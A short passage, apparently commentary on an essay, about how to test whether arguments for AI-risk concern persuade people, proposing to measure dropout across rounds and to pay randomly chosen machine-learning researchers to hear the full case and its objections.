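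The number of people who drop out at each round would be more informative than agreement at the end, since fewer people should drop out when the arguments are stronger. Preventing dropout altogether would be better still. The closest example is the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics, who heard out the case for concern and barely changed their minds. That fits the essay's prediction, but they were sceptics to begin with. A fairer test would choose machine-learning researchers at random and pay them to hear the whole case and the best objections to it.
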